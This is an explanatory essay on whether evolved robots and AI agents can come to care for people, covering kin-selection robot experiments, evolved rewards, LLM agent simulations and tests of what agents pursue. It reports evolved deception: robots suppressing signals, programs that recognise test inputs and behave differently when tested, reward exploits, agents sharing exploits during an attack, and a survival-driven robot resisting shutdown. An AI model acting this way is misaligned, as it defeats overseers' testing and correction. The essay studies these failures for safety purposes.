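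At first the robots shared about half of their food, because their genes were random. Sharing became common where relatedness was greater than c/b and rare where it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Where the two were equal, selection favored neither sharing nor withholding, so average sharing stayed near one half while the 20 populations diverged at random.

The setup favoured the rule in one respect, since the benefits added up and didn't depend on how many others were sharing. The genetics were much less favourable. Simple versions of the rule assume that genes have small, independent effects, but in the two treatments Waibel and colleagues examined, more than 40% of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and the effect of a mutation depended on another gene in almost 60% of cases. Mutations in neural networks usually have large, interdependent effects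 like these, so it is useful to know that the rule still worked.

These robots were altruistic only in their behaviour. They couldn't recognise or remember one another, and nothing in the experiment required a robot to detect how another was doing. This result alone is therefore not enough to design a robot that cares about someone.

### Why the rule leaves humans out

A human carries none of the water robot's genotype, so the relatedness between them is 0. If engineers evolved a fleet of robots that share battery charge, warn each other about stairs and carry damaged members to the workshop, Hamilton's rule would explain why these habits spread among related robots, but it would give no reason for them to extend to people. In Waibel and colleagues' experiment, unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even when sharing gave the others a hundred times what the sharer lost.

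Unrelated robots may even avoid helping each other. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compared robots paired with clones to robots paired with strangers, in ten runs of 500 generations each. Clones evolved to help each other often. Robots paired with strangers helped less often than they did when they could not see their partner and could help only by accident.

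Robots that couldn't tell people from other robots could help people by mistake. But helping a person would lower a robot's fitness with no benefit in return, so selection would favour robots that could tell the difference.

Robots can also become kin without descending from the same parents. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, robots that learn from one another can give up some of their own chance of survival to help those they share information with. A fleet that shares software updates might count as one family in this sense, but that family would not include the fleet's owners.

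So the selection test has to include humans. If the fitness function gives a robot w points for each unit of benefit to a person, helping people spreads when wb > c, where b is the benefit to the person and c is the cost to the robot. Here w plays the same role as relatedness does among kin. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, w has to be more than one third, the same threshold as for relatedness.

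Selection will also build the score's limits into the robot's behavior. If w is 0.5, helping a person adds at most 1.5 to the robot's score. The robot would evolve to neglect a person when reaching them lowers its score by more than that, for example when they are at the top of the stairs.

### Robots that evolved to hide food

Competition between robots affects what information they reveal, as well as what they share. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated 100 groups of ten robots in an arena with food in one corner and poison in the opposite one. The food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. The top 20% of individuals reproduced,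 and the program sorted their offspring into new groups at random, so group members weren't kin.

Each robot could also flash a blue light that the others could see. When the experimenters made the robots flash at random, the blue light revealed where the food was, because robots that had found food stayed beside it. The robots evolved to approach blue light. This disadvantaged the robots already at the food, since only eight of the ten could fit around it and they sometimes pushed each other off.

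The experimenters then let the flashing evolve. The light's usefulness as a guide to food peaked at generation 16, then fell quickly as robots stopped flashing near food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food. Flashing did not directly reduce a robot's fitness, so the pressure to hide the food came entirely from competition.

The robots never became completely secretive, and 11.2% still flashed more than half the time when near food. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so a robot lost less by flashing and selection for secrecy weakened.

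Mitri, Floreano and Keller's follow-up, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), found that unrelated robots evolved unreliable signals, while highly related ones evolved signals that reliably marked the food. How often robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were, so a designer can't judge how reliable an evolved robot is by how much it reports. If water robots compete for individual scores, those that don't report a room full of thirsty people may leave the most descendants.

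### Evolving a reward for other agents' success

The robots so far evolved fixed behaviour. For an agent that learns, evolution can change the reward instead, and a reward that rises when others do well is closer to care. A DeepMind team tried this in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, using two games in which five agents collect apples:

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing.
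- In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks everything quickly is left with none.

Each agent learned from its own apples plus an evolved extra reward. A tiny neural network calculated the extra reward from how much every player had recently earned, with older earnings fading by 2.5% per step. The population had 50 agents, and the program kept drawing new groups of five. The team varied who played with whom and whether each agent had its own reward network:

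| How agents met | Evolved reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 0 points in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| At random | One for each agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | Same as with random meetings |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One for each agent | Very high in both games |
| At random | One shared by all five players | About as high |

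When agents met at random and had their own reward networks, selection made the rewards selfish. Matching cooperators with each other prevented this because generous agents then mostly helped other generous agents, which has the same effect as high relatedness. However, the matching needs a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is, and the experimenters supplied that measure themselves.

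All five players in a game used the shared reward network, whose fitness was the group's total score, while each agent's policy was still selected on its own score. In Hamilton's terms, the players' reward networks were clones, so a network that made one player help another benefited a copy of itself.

In Cleanup, agents evolved a simple reward for others getting apples. Harvest seems to have needed a more complicated reward, perhaps to stop others from picking too much. These results are better evidence of evolved care than a sharing neuron, because the agents learned for themselves how to help. But each agent knew exactly what the others had earned. The team suggests testing noisy and deceptive signals next, and a robot that had to judge thirst from someone's face would encounter both.

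The reward also covered only the five players. To extend it to people, a designer would have to give the network information about how people are doing and add their welfare to the group's score. If the designer added only the information, nothing in the reward would favour helping people.

### Writing kinship into the reward

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, skipped the search and wrote relatedness straight into the reward. Each agent has a genotype, which is just a list of labels, and its reward is

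r*<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> h(g<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>j</sub>) r<sub>j</sub>

where r<sub>i</sub> is agent i's own payoff and h is the fraction of labels that agents i and j share. If two agents share three labels out of four, each counts the other's payoff at three quarters of its value. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helping then brings the helper 2.25 − 1 = 1.25.

The experiment had 64 agents, one for every possible genotype of six two-valued labels. They learned by Q-learning while playing prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does. The agents could recognise each opponent but couldn't see its genotype. They learned to help opponents whose similarity to themselves was above c/b and to refuse the others. Without the added term, every agent refused everyone.

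In a second experiment, agents couldn't recognise opponents and had to treat them all alike. Helping was more common when agents mostly met others with their own genotype.

The match with Hamilton's rule is unsurprising because the reward contains the rule, but the result shows that ordinary learners can find the behaviour the rule implies. The reward also produces relationships that fixed teams can't, such as an agent that cooperates with two others who are hostile to each other. No genotype evolved in these experiments, so they don't show that selection would keep such a reward. A designer could give people the same labels as the robots, but that would be a hand-written instruction to care about people, and it would still be difficult to measure how they are doing.

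### Moral types in a simulated tribe

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, used language models to play hunter-gatherers in a world described in text. The agents gather plants, hunt, talk, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each run starts with eight agents, two of each moral type:

- Universal agents help everyone and harm no one, even when others exploit them.
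- Reciprocal agents help those who treat others as they do.
- Kin-focused agents help only their family.
- Selfish agents help nobody, including their own children.

The researchers counted how often each type still had living members after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
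| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in only 4 of the 20 runs. When food was scarce, they attacked each other first because they saw their own type as direct competitors. Universal agents did well when types were hidden because they never had to work out whom to trust, and others rarely mistook them for enemies. Reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged a potential ally and lost its help.

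Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. This follows partly from their definitions, since newborns start with very little health and usually need a parent to feed them, which selfish parents never do. Most settings had only four runs, so the differences between the other types could be due to chance.

The prompt fixed each agent's type, and children inherited it without mutation, so a selfish agent could never appear in a universal family and live off its relatives' generosity. The simulation therefore leaves out the main threat to altruism in evolutionary theory.

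The kin-focused agents are the most worrying for people who would live alongside evolved robots. They did best when food was plentiful, partly by accepting help from universal agents and giving the surplus to their own families. A robot could similarly treat other robots as family and people as useful outsiders.

### Recreating a parent's caring drive

Parents are the most familiar case of a powerful agent that looks after a weaker one with different wants. They want things to go well for the child, usually without thinking about spreading their genes. This drive also persists through large changes in the surroundings. Stray animals, for example, raise their young in cities. One proposal is to recreate such a drive in simulation, find out how it works and then build a version that makes artificial agents care for people.

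The simulation might go like this:

1. Train an agent to survive in a varied world.
2. Place a weak "baby" agent beside it. From then on, the parent's whole reward is how long the baby survives.
3. Let the baby grow stronger and perhaps have a baby of its own, so that care has to continue over generations.
4. Keep changing the world, so that no fixed routine for baby care works everywhere.
5. If the parent seems to care, look inside its network for the parts responsible. Disable them one at a time, and try to change which agent the parent protects.
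6. Rebuild the mechanism from scratch with humans as its target.

Selection favors parents that care for their young because the two are closely related, but it does not favor robots that care for people, because they are unrelated. The last step of the proposal would address this by redirecting the care mechanism toward people after it has evolved.

The proposal does not report any attempt to do this. Its central assumption is that a caring drive has a separable part that determines who receives care. Imprinting in goslings suggests that attachment to a parent has such a part, but a parent's care for its young may work differently.

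The drive may also not be good for the people it targeted. Survival time is a poor measure of a child's welfare, because a parent could maximise it by locking the baby in a safe room. Parents in nature abandon their young when food runs short, so the search might produce robots that care but stop caring under some conditions. People often direct parental feelings at pets, but also neuter them and breed them to stay cute. A robot with a strong caring drive might likewise find something more satisfying to look after than us, or reshape us to be easier to look after.

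The human drive may also be simpler than it looks. Perhaps parents find babies' crying unpleasant and their smiles pleasant, and learn most of the rest from their culture. A simulation without a culture would then produce only the simple part. Byrnes, who would rather work out the reward from neuroscience, also doubts that the simulation would be worth running.

### Deriving care from a vulnerable body

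Another proposal expects care to grow out of having a body that can break. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, start from two facts about living things. They are part of the world they act on, so the world can damage their senses, limbs and minds. And they drift towards death unless they keep working against it. The argument then runs:

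1. An agent in this position needs a drive to keep its body within safe limits.
2. Over a long life in an unpredictable world, the best way to stay safe is to keep many options open. The measure for this is empowerment, the agent's influence over what happens next.
3. Other agents can add to those options or destroy them, so the agent has to understand what they need and what they can do.
4. Groups that work together can usually reach more futures than agents on their own, so it pays to protect others' ability to act.
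5. A vulnerable agent doesn't fully control even its own body. The line between itself and the world depends partly on what it can predict and coordinate with, so a reliable partner can come to count as part of itself.

The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment of its own, but it cites two relevant results. In one, simulated agents had to keep their internal states in balance to survive. They didn't help a partner when they could only observe its state, but they did once the partner's imbalance counted in their own drive. In the other, an agent sought as much variety as possible in its actions and states. When its representation included the states of a "pet", it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move about more.

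Both results support the idea that an agent will care for another whose condition feeds into its own drives. They give much less support to the claim that vulnerability produces this link, because in both cases the experimenters built it in. The agents that merely observed their partners didn't help, although they were vulnerable too. Evolution could create the link, but by Hamilton's rule it would do so only where helping increased the helper's inclusive fitness.

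The fourth step has a similar weakness. It gives a robot a reason to protect people only while they help preserve the range of actions available to it. A robot that could repair and charge itself might have little reason to protect a frail person who needs water every two hours.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a drive to survive might resist being switched off. They argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. They offer no test of either claim. The first experiment would make the robot choose between its own safety and a person's.

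### Does selection breed selfishness?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution would instead push AI systems towards selfishness. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* as follows. Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems developed in competition will meet all three conditions. Selection usually favours creatures that look after themselves and gather resources, and produces altruism only in special cases, such as between relatives or where favours are returned. AIs far more capable than people would have no human relatives and little need for favours from people.

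Boudry and Friederich accept that the three conditions will hold, but point out that they also hold for dogs. Breeders have selected many dogs for being gentle and obedient, and have killed or refused to breed from aggressive ones. When people choose which individuals have offspring, they domesticate the population, and its traits depend on what they want. Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody makes that choice.

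By this standard, every experiment in this section in which people wrote the fitness function was domestication, including the one with robots that hid food. The experimenters didn't want secretive robots, but breeding from the individuals that ate the most also produced secrecy. Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated doesn't mean safe, and give fighting dogs and military AI as examples. Breeders intended the dangerous traits in those cases, but Mitri and colleagues' robots show that breeders can also produce selfishness unintentionally.

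Deception is a harder problem for the reply, because an AI that knew what its breeders were looking for could pretend to be gentle. Boudry and Friederich object that the AI would already have to be selfish to want to do this, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. They add that selection could cause the selfishness only if it built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

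The first objection isn't decisive, because selfishness could first arise through mutation or earlier training. The real disagreement is over the second. Designers can breed out selfishness if they can see it while it is slight, but if they can judge only behaviour, they will breed out the selfish agents that behave badly and keep the ones that behave well when tested.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, blind selection could take over and the result could be very dangerous.

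### What happened when nobody selected for humans

*Interactive Alignment*, by the economist Sylvain Chassang, simulates something close to that case. The simulation has 100 farms, each run by a language model that follows a short written constitution. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In each round 40 farms die, and farms that invested more are more likely to take over the empty plots and pass on their constitutions. The models also revise their constitutions, and each farm has a 25% chance per round of having one principle rewritten from scratch.

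Beer given to humans does not help a farm grow, so the selection test excludes humans. This makes the problem harder than it was for Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherers, whose generosity fed other members of the tribe and strengthened the group. Even a population of only generous farms gains nothing from giving beer to humans.

The farms can still police each other, because they see a partner's constitution before they trade. Chassang compared four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each:

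| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to giving | 21.6% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about their own partners | 26.7% | 3,472 |
| Apply the trading rules strictly only while giving is common, and give less to partners who don't give | 33.0% | 4,334 |

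All four constitutions began with a promise to give half. Under the first three, giving had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. It declined more slowly under the fourth. The promises usually faded gradually, as they became vaguer or conditional, or were replaced by advice about seeds and growth.

Mathematically, policing fails because farms that refuse to trade with selfish ones lose nothing by stopping if nobody checks. Once enough have stopped, selfish farms find partners. A rule that also punishes farms that fail to punish selfish ones prevents this, and it defeats a single selfish mutant, which can find nobody to trade with.

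But mutants keep arriving, and when humans get half the beer, strict enforcers grow faster than selfish farms only while selfish farms are less than a third of the population. Above that share, selfish farms have enough partners among themselves, and they keep everything they make. A smaller run of chance events can therefore turn a population of all enforcers into all selfish farms than can turn it back. By Chassang's formula, a population of just 11 farms with rare mutations would spend only about a thousandth of its time in the all-enforcer state.

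The fourth constitution is an attempt to survive such periods. In the theoretical version, enforcers act selfishly when they are in the minority and return to giving when their numbers recover. The population then consists entirely of enforcers at least half the time. The simulation did worse, probably because there are many more ways to weaken a promise than to restore it. The strategy also has a drawback for people, because the farms give least when the fewest others are giving.

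The rates of death and rewriting were set high to save computation, so the simulation doesn't show how fast real systems would drift. It also has no humans who can close down a selfish farm. Its result supports the warning about feral AI but doesn't establish what would happen under competent breeding.

Boudry and Friederich disagree more directly with Chassang about copying between agents. Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers borrow improvements from each other's systems, lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens. Chassang compares such copying to bacteria passing each other rings of DNA, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. A way around a safeguard could likewise spread between agents through shared text or code, without any agent reproducing.

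Chassang sees signs of this in the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents used a shared message board to exchange exploits and recruit others. Later agents adopted an earlier agent's mistaken belief about how their task was scored. Official reports don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. People therefore still controlled which agents existed, although they didn't control which ideas spread among them.

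## Testing what an evolved agent learned to pursue

Breeders can select against selfishness only if they can detect it, and an agent's good behavior in the environment where it evolved may depend on conditions that don't hold anywhere else. A series of tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort, can rule out many of these explanations.

Shkolnikov ran several of these tests on the dish simulation. Each controller consists of twenty numbers, lives longer near food and receives no stated objective. The dish contains two dots, one of which is the food, and the body senses the direction and strength of each dot's signal. A weak built-in command pushes the body towards an estimate of the food's position, and the controller adds its own push. Each condition had 2,048 lines of descent, lasted 100 controller lifetimes and ran three times with different random seeds. The main measure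 is occupancy, the share of time the body spends near food in the last twenty lifetimes.

### Compare it with an agent that senses nothing

In World 1, the easier version of the dish, selection produced the constant backward push. Shkolnikov replaced the controller with a fixed push, tried a grid of strengths and directions, and got the same improvement in occupancy from a push straight backward. The rise in occupancy is therefore not enough to show that the controllers had learned to steer by their sensors.

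The trick depends on the simulated body updating its heading only above a certain speed. The backward push keeps the body below that speed, so its heading freezes and the push always points the same way across the dish. Together, the push and the built-in command hold the body just inside the food zone. A hand-built controller that did steer by its sensors scored higher, so a better solution existed, but selection produced an easier one.

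In World 2 the food moved while the estimate of its position stayed out of date, so a constant push was no longer enough. The best constant push reached an occupancy of 0.405. The evolved controllers reached 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 in the three runs, all above the hand-built controller's 0.674. Populations whose lifetimes didn't depend on food stayed below the blind baseline, so mutation alone doesn't explain the result.

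A weak baseline makes the comparison less informative. Shkolnikov's figure of 0.405 is the limit for constant pushes, and a blind controller that turned at scheduled times might do better. For walking robots, a constant push would be far too weak a baseline. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved the joints in simple rhythms that ignored all sensors and got respectable scores in five simulated walking environments. A high walking score is therefore weak evidence that a robot is responding to anything it senses.

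An evolved robot that brings people water could be compared with a blind one that drives a fixed route through the house every two hours, holding out a cup. If the blind robot delivers nearly as many drinks, the evolved robot's score is weak evidence that it can find thirsty people. If the evolved robot delivers far more, it must be using some information about its surroundings.

### Remove inputs one at a time

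The next step is to find out which information the controllers use. In World 2, occupancy fell sharply when Shkolnikov removed the signal for the food's direction, so the controllers depended on that signal.

The same test is also informative for current robots, most of which learn from demonstrations instead of evolving. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. When the experimenters removed the bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

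Removing an input can mislead the designer in two ways. The robot has never seen a blank camera image, so its score may fall just because the image is unfamiliar. Replacing the live image with a recording from a different trial avoids this. And if the robot can find a person by either face or voice, removing one may change nothing, so the designer also has to remove inputs in pairs.

Disabling parts that seem irrelevant is also worthwhile. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results from researchers who evolve programs and robots. In one, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two frequencies apart. The circuit performed worse when he switched off elements that had no connection to the main circuit, because evolution had used some subtle electromagnetic effect between those elements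 and the main circuit.

An agent can need an input without having a goal about that input. A robot that serves water needs its camera just as much to find tables as to find thirsty people.

### Separate the cue from what mattered

To tell those two robots apart, the designer needs situations in which thirst and tables don't go together. Moving the thirsty person to the garden is the obvious one, but it isn't enough by itself:

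| Situation | Robot that seeks thirsty people | Robot that seeks tables | Robot that needs both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty person at the table | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Thirsty person in the garden | Goes | Stays away | Stays away |
| Person at the table who isn't thirsty | Stays away | Goes | Stays away |

In the dish, the food had always been at the same dot, so following that dot's signal and staying near food were the same behaviour. Shkolnikov then moved the food to the other dot. Populations that had stopped evolving reached occupancies of 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198, while those that went on evolving came to rely on the new dot and reached 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715. Selection had favoured long life, but the controllers had no sensor for how fast their clocks were running, so a dot's signal was the closest substitute they could follow.

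*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how common such separating cases must be in training. A simulated mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese, which was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, mice kept running to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the training mazes to have the cheese off the dish.

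The researchers also scored the mice as if the corner had been the goal. A mouse that misses the cheese may just be bad at mazes, but if it also reliably reaches the corner, it can navigate mazes and has learned the wrong goal.

One remedy was to let a second program choose the training mazes in which the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program keeps choosing such mazes. This worked in the corner task when only 1% of the available mazes distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. An evolutionary search could choose its test buildings in the same way, provided the fitness function is also correct in the unusual buildings.

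A robot can succeed after many changes to a scene without being tested on what it learned to pursue. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that leave the familiar movement correct, such as rewording an instruction, from changes that require a different movement, such as swapping two objects. Two current robot models handled the first kind much better than the second. In 381 targeted trials of one model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, 69% ended in a movement from its demonstrations or a mixture of such movements, and only 27% met the changed requirement or came close.

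In nine of those trials, the experimenters swapped two objects and then shifted the one now in the target's old place. Each time, the arm accurately tracked the shifted object, although the instruction named the other one. The arm would have passed a test that measured only whether it responded to its camera. When Chen and colleagues trained a real arm on examples in which the same instruction required different movements, its success at unfamiliar positions rose from 3 out of 40 to 35 out of 40, with no more demonstrations than before.

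This kind of test depends on the tester thinking of the right cue. If every thirsty person in the test buildings also has a dry cough, a robot that seeks coughs will pass in both the kitchen and the garden.

### Freeze evolution and change the world

The designer should stop evolution before changing the test environment. If selection continues during the test, the result reflects the evolutionary search as well as the agents. Some controllers fail, others replace them, and average performance recovers even if no single controller could cope with the change.

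In World 3, Shkolnikov let controllers learn to use the food signal, then swapped its left and right halfway through the run. Frozen populations fell below 1% occupancy, worse than the roughly 3% that random controllers reached in World 2, because they still steered skilfully by a signal that now led them away from food. Populations that kept evolving recovered to above the blind baseline in all three runs, as controllers that read the signal the other way round spread.

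How well the populations recovered depended on how mutation worked. In the successful populations, mutation size was heritable. With one fixed mutation size, occupancy stayed near zero in every run, and with another it reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048 in three runs. Results that differ this much across so few runs can show that recovery is possible, but not how often to expect it.

Shkolnikov acknowledges several limits of the experiment. The 2,048 lines of descent in a run share the same world and random numbers, so each run counts as one observation, and each condition has only three. The experiment used one kind of simulated body and one kind of food, and didn't test larger controllers or agents that plan or remember.

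It also gives little evidence about what goal a controller had, if a set of twenty numbers can have one. A person who puts on glasses that swap left and right stumbles at first and then adjusts, because they can tell that they aren't getting where they meant to go. A frozen controller in the dish couldn't adjust this way because it had no way to detect its failure.

The test is more informative for agents that learn during their lives, if the designer freezes the outer loop and leaves the inner one running. Suppose somebody mirrors the water robot's camera image, moves the tables away from the thirsty people and lets the robot relearn its way around. If it relearns to deliver drinks, its reward probably depends on people drinking, but if it relearns to park beside tables, its reward depends on the tables. What the robot relearns is better evidence about its reward than anything it does by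 habit, though it could have more than one reward.

Many changes are uninformative as tests. The old controllers often remained effective when the strength of the body's motor or the size of the food changed, so a designer who tried only those changes would have concluded that the controllers were robust.

### Try unseen environments

Each test so far targets a suspected mistake. To find mistakes nobody suspects, the designer can put the agent in many new situations and look for patterns in its choices.

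*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* did this with 108 agents trained by reinforcement learning to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Some learned one target, and others learned a second one afterwards. The researchers offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They used three quarters of the pairs to give each object an Elo score, the kind REvolve gave its reward functions. These scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

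That result is surprisingly orderly, since the agents never had to choose between such objects during training. Shape affected the scores more than colour did, so an agent trained on a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Agents trained on one target and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second lacked them. Engineers who train an evolved robot further after selection ends should therefore check for remnants of its earlier goals.

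A designer could build the same kind of table for the water robot by offering it pairs of options, such as a thirsty child in the hallway and an adult at the table who isn't thirsty. The table would predict the robot's choices among the kinds of options tested, but it wouldn't reveal goals that the pairs didn't involve.

Testing a robot in many buildings supports conclusions only about buildings like those tested. A robot that fails in 1% of buildings has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 randomly chosen ones without a mistake, so a clean record in 300 suggests a failure rate below 1%. But if all 300 are family homes, the result provides very little evidence about how the robot would perform in hospitals.

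### Shift the balance of power

An agent may help people in every building because helping benefits the agent itself. *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* describes two simple games that psychologists use to separate this motive from concern for others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share some money and the other can accept or reject the offer. A selfish proposer may offer a fair share to avoid rejection. In the dictator game, the second player must accept any offer, so people who still give probably care about the other player.

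Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, work out what experiments of this kind can establish about AI agents. Suppose an agent gives up something so that another can have more. That alone doesn't show care, since the agent may expect a favour in return or want the other agent to succeed at a goal they share. The experimenter therefore changes one thing at a time:

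- Keep the partner the same, but vary whether it will find out what the agent did. If the agent gives less in secret, some of its giving was for the sake of a return.
- Give the agent partners that are equally useful to it but differ in other ways. If it treats them differently, it probably cares about some more than others. If it treats them alike, the result is uninformative, because it may care about all of them equally or about none.
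- Make the partner's interests directly opposed to the agent's. An agent that cares about its partner should go on helping, while one that helped only because they shared goals should stop.

Perrault and Wilder tried such experiments on language models in a simulated world where each model had to earn credits to pay its running costs. Different models cooperated for different reasons. Rewording the task could also greatly change a model's behaviour, so results from one setting don't reliably predict behaviour in another.

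In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested language models with unequal power. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original $120. When all four had equal power, GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, kept the pool going to the end in all five runs. When one copy, the "king", moved last and could take everything left, the pool never survived.

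The payoffs suggest that poor planning is at least part of the explanation, although the behavior looks like selfishness that emerged once nobody could stop it. With equal power, the four GPT-5 agents earned 925 in total, or about 231 each. With a king, all four together earned 185, so the king must have earned less than it would have as an equal. A test that gives one agent power over the others therefore needs a check on competence, as the maze test did.

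GPT-4o, an older model, is the more instructive case. Its pool survived in every run with a king, but the king's behavior is consistent with protecting its own future income. In the run that Borah shows in detail, the king took very little until the last round, then took a large share. In that round, each extra dollar taken pays the king 33 cents and reduces everyone's share of the remainder by 25 cents, including its own. The king therefore gains 8 cents, while the other three lose a total of 75 cents. A king that valued the others' earnings at even an eighth of its own would have left the money in the pool.

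The test for the water robot would compare trials in which people control the charger and can switch the robot off with trials in which it charges itself and nobody can interfere. The trials should include a last day, after which the robot has nothing to gain from anyone's goodwill.

Continued help is good evidence of care only if the robot responds to incentives. Waibel and colleagues' food-sharing robots would have passed any such test, because they couldn't tell one partner from another and shared food by a fixed rule. If a very capable robot can tell that the shift in power is staged, it may go on helping because it expects people to take the power back.

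### Exploits and how researchers repaired them

When a test does reveal an exploit, the right repair depends on the cause. The score may have been too loose, the simulator may have had a fault, or the environment may have been too narrow. These cases come from Lehman and colleagues:

| Cause | Task | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose score | Move quickly over ten seconds | Tall creatures that fell over | Let the body settle before scoring starts |
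| Loose score | Jump high, measured at the body's centre of gravity | Tall towers that never moved | Measure the height of the block that started lowest |
| Loose score | Fix a sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list | Stricter tests |
| Simulator fault | Swim quickly | Creatures that twitched small body parts and gained energy from errors in the physics | Correct the physics |
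| Simulator fault | Move a soft body across the ground | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground and bounced along as the simulator pushed them out | Larger minimum size, more damping and finer time steps |
| Simulator fault | Get around walls in a video game | Robots that wiggled up the walls | Close the loophole |
| Narrow environment | Learn which foods are poisonous | Networks that ignored the food and ate every second item, because food and poison always alternated | Randomise the order |

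The first fix to a flawed score often fails. After Peter Krcah changed the jumping score to follow the lowest block, some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. They were long poles with a heavy top, which kicked off and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Krcah discovered this by watching them, because the scores alone looked like a success. Lehman and colleagues recommend watching simulated solutions regularly and looking for loopholes as an opponent would.

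More recent systems have the same trouble. AlphaEvolve evolves computer code by using a language model to mutate it, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that exploits are a frequent problem in AlphaEvolve experiments. One user's program got a better score by redefining what the length of a list meant. The team had added an AI critic to check each experiment for known loopholes before it started. The critic caught many, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search.

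An evolved agent can behave differently when it is being tested. In one older case, Charles Ofria was evolving self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from getting faster at copying themselves. He measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying, which let them pass.

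Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the real environment. Programs evolved to do the task that sped up their copying only some of the time, which gave fast programs a fair chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the real environment and deleting any program that was about to outpace its ancestors. None of these programs could plan or intend to deceive anyone, but deleting those that failed the test was enough to produce programs that behaved differently when tested.

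### Why continued evolution can undo a passed test

A test result describes only the agents tested. If robots keep evolving while in use, the result may not hold for their descendants, which will be selected for whatever helps a robot get copied in the real world.

Suppose the robots in a fleet slow down near sleeping people and deliver fewer drinks as a result. At first, 1 robot in 1,000 has a mutation that stops it from slowing down, and these mutants leave 10% more copies per generation. An inspector who tests 100 robots at random at this stage has a 90% chance of finding no mutants and passing the fleet. After 40 generations, about 4% of the robots are mutants, and the same inspection would miss them only about 1 time in 80. After 73 generations, half the robots are mutants. Regular retesting therefore works far better than a single thorough test.

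An experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows this kind of loss. Simulated organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours, and populations evolved to do so when the penalty to an organism's own reproduction was small. The researchers then increased the penalty and let evolution continue, and most populations soon lost the genes for releasing the substance. A few kept them every time the researchers repeated the run, because those genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so almost any mutation that stopped the release also seriously harmed its carrier.

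A designer might copy this by building considerate behaviour into circuits the robot can't work without. That would slow the loss of the behaviour, but only until a mutation separates it from the functions the robot needs.

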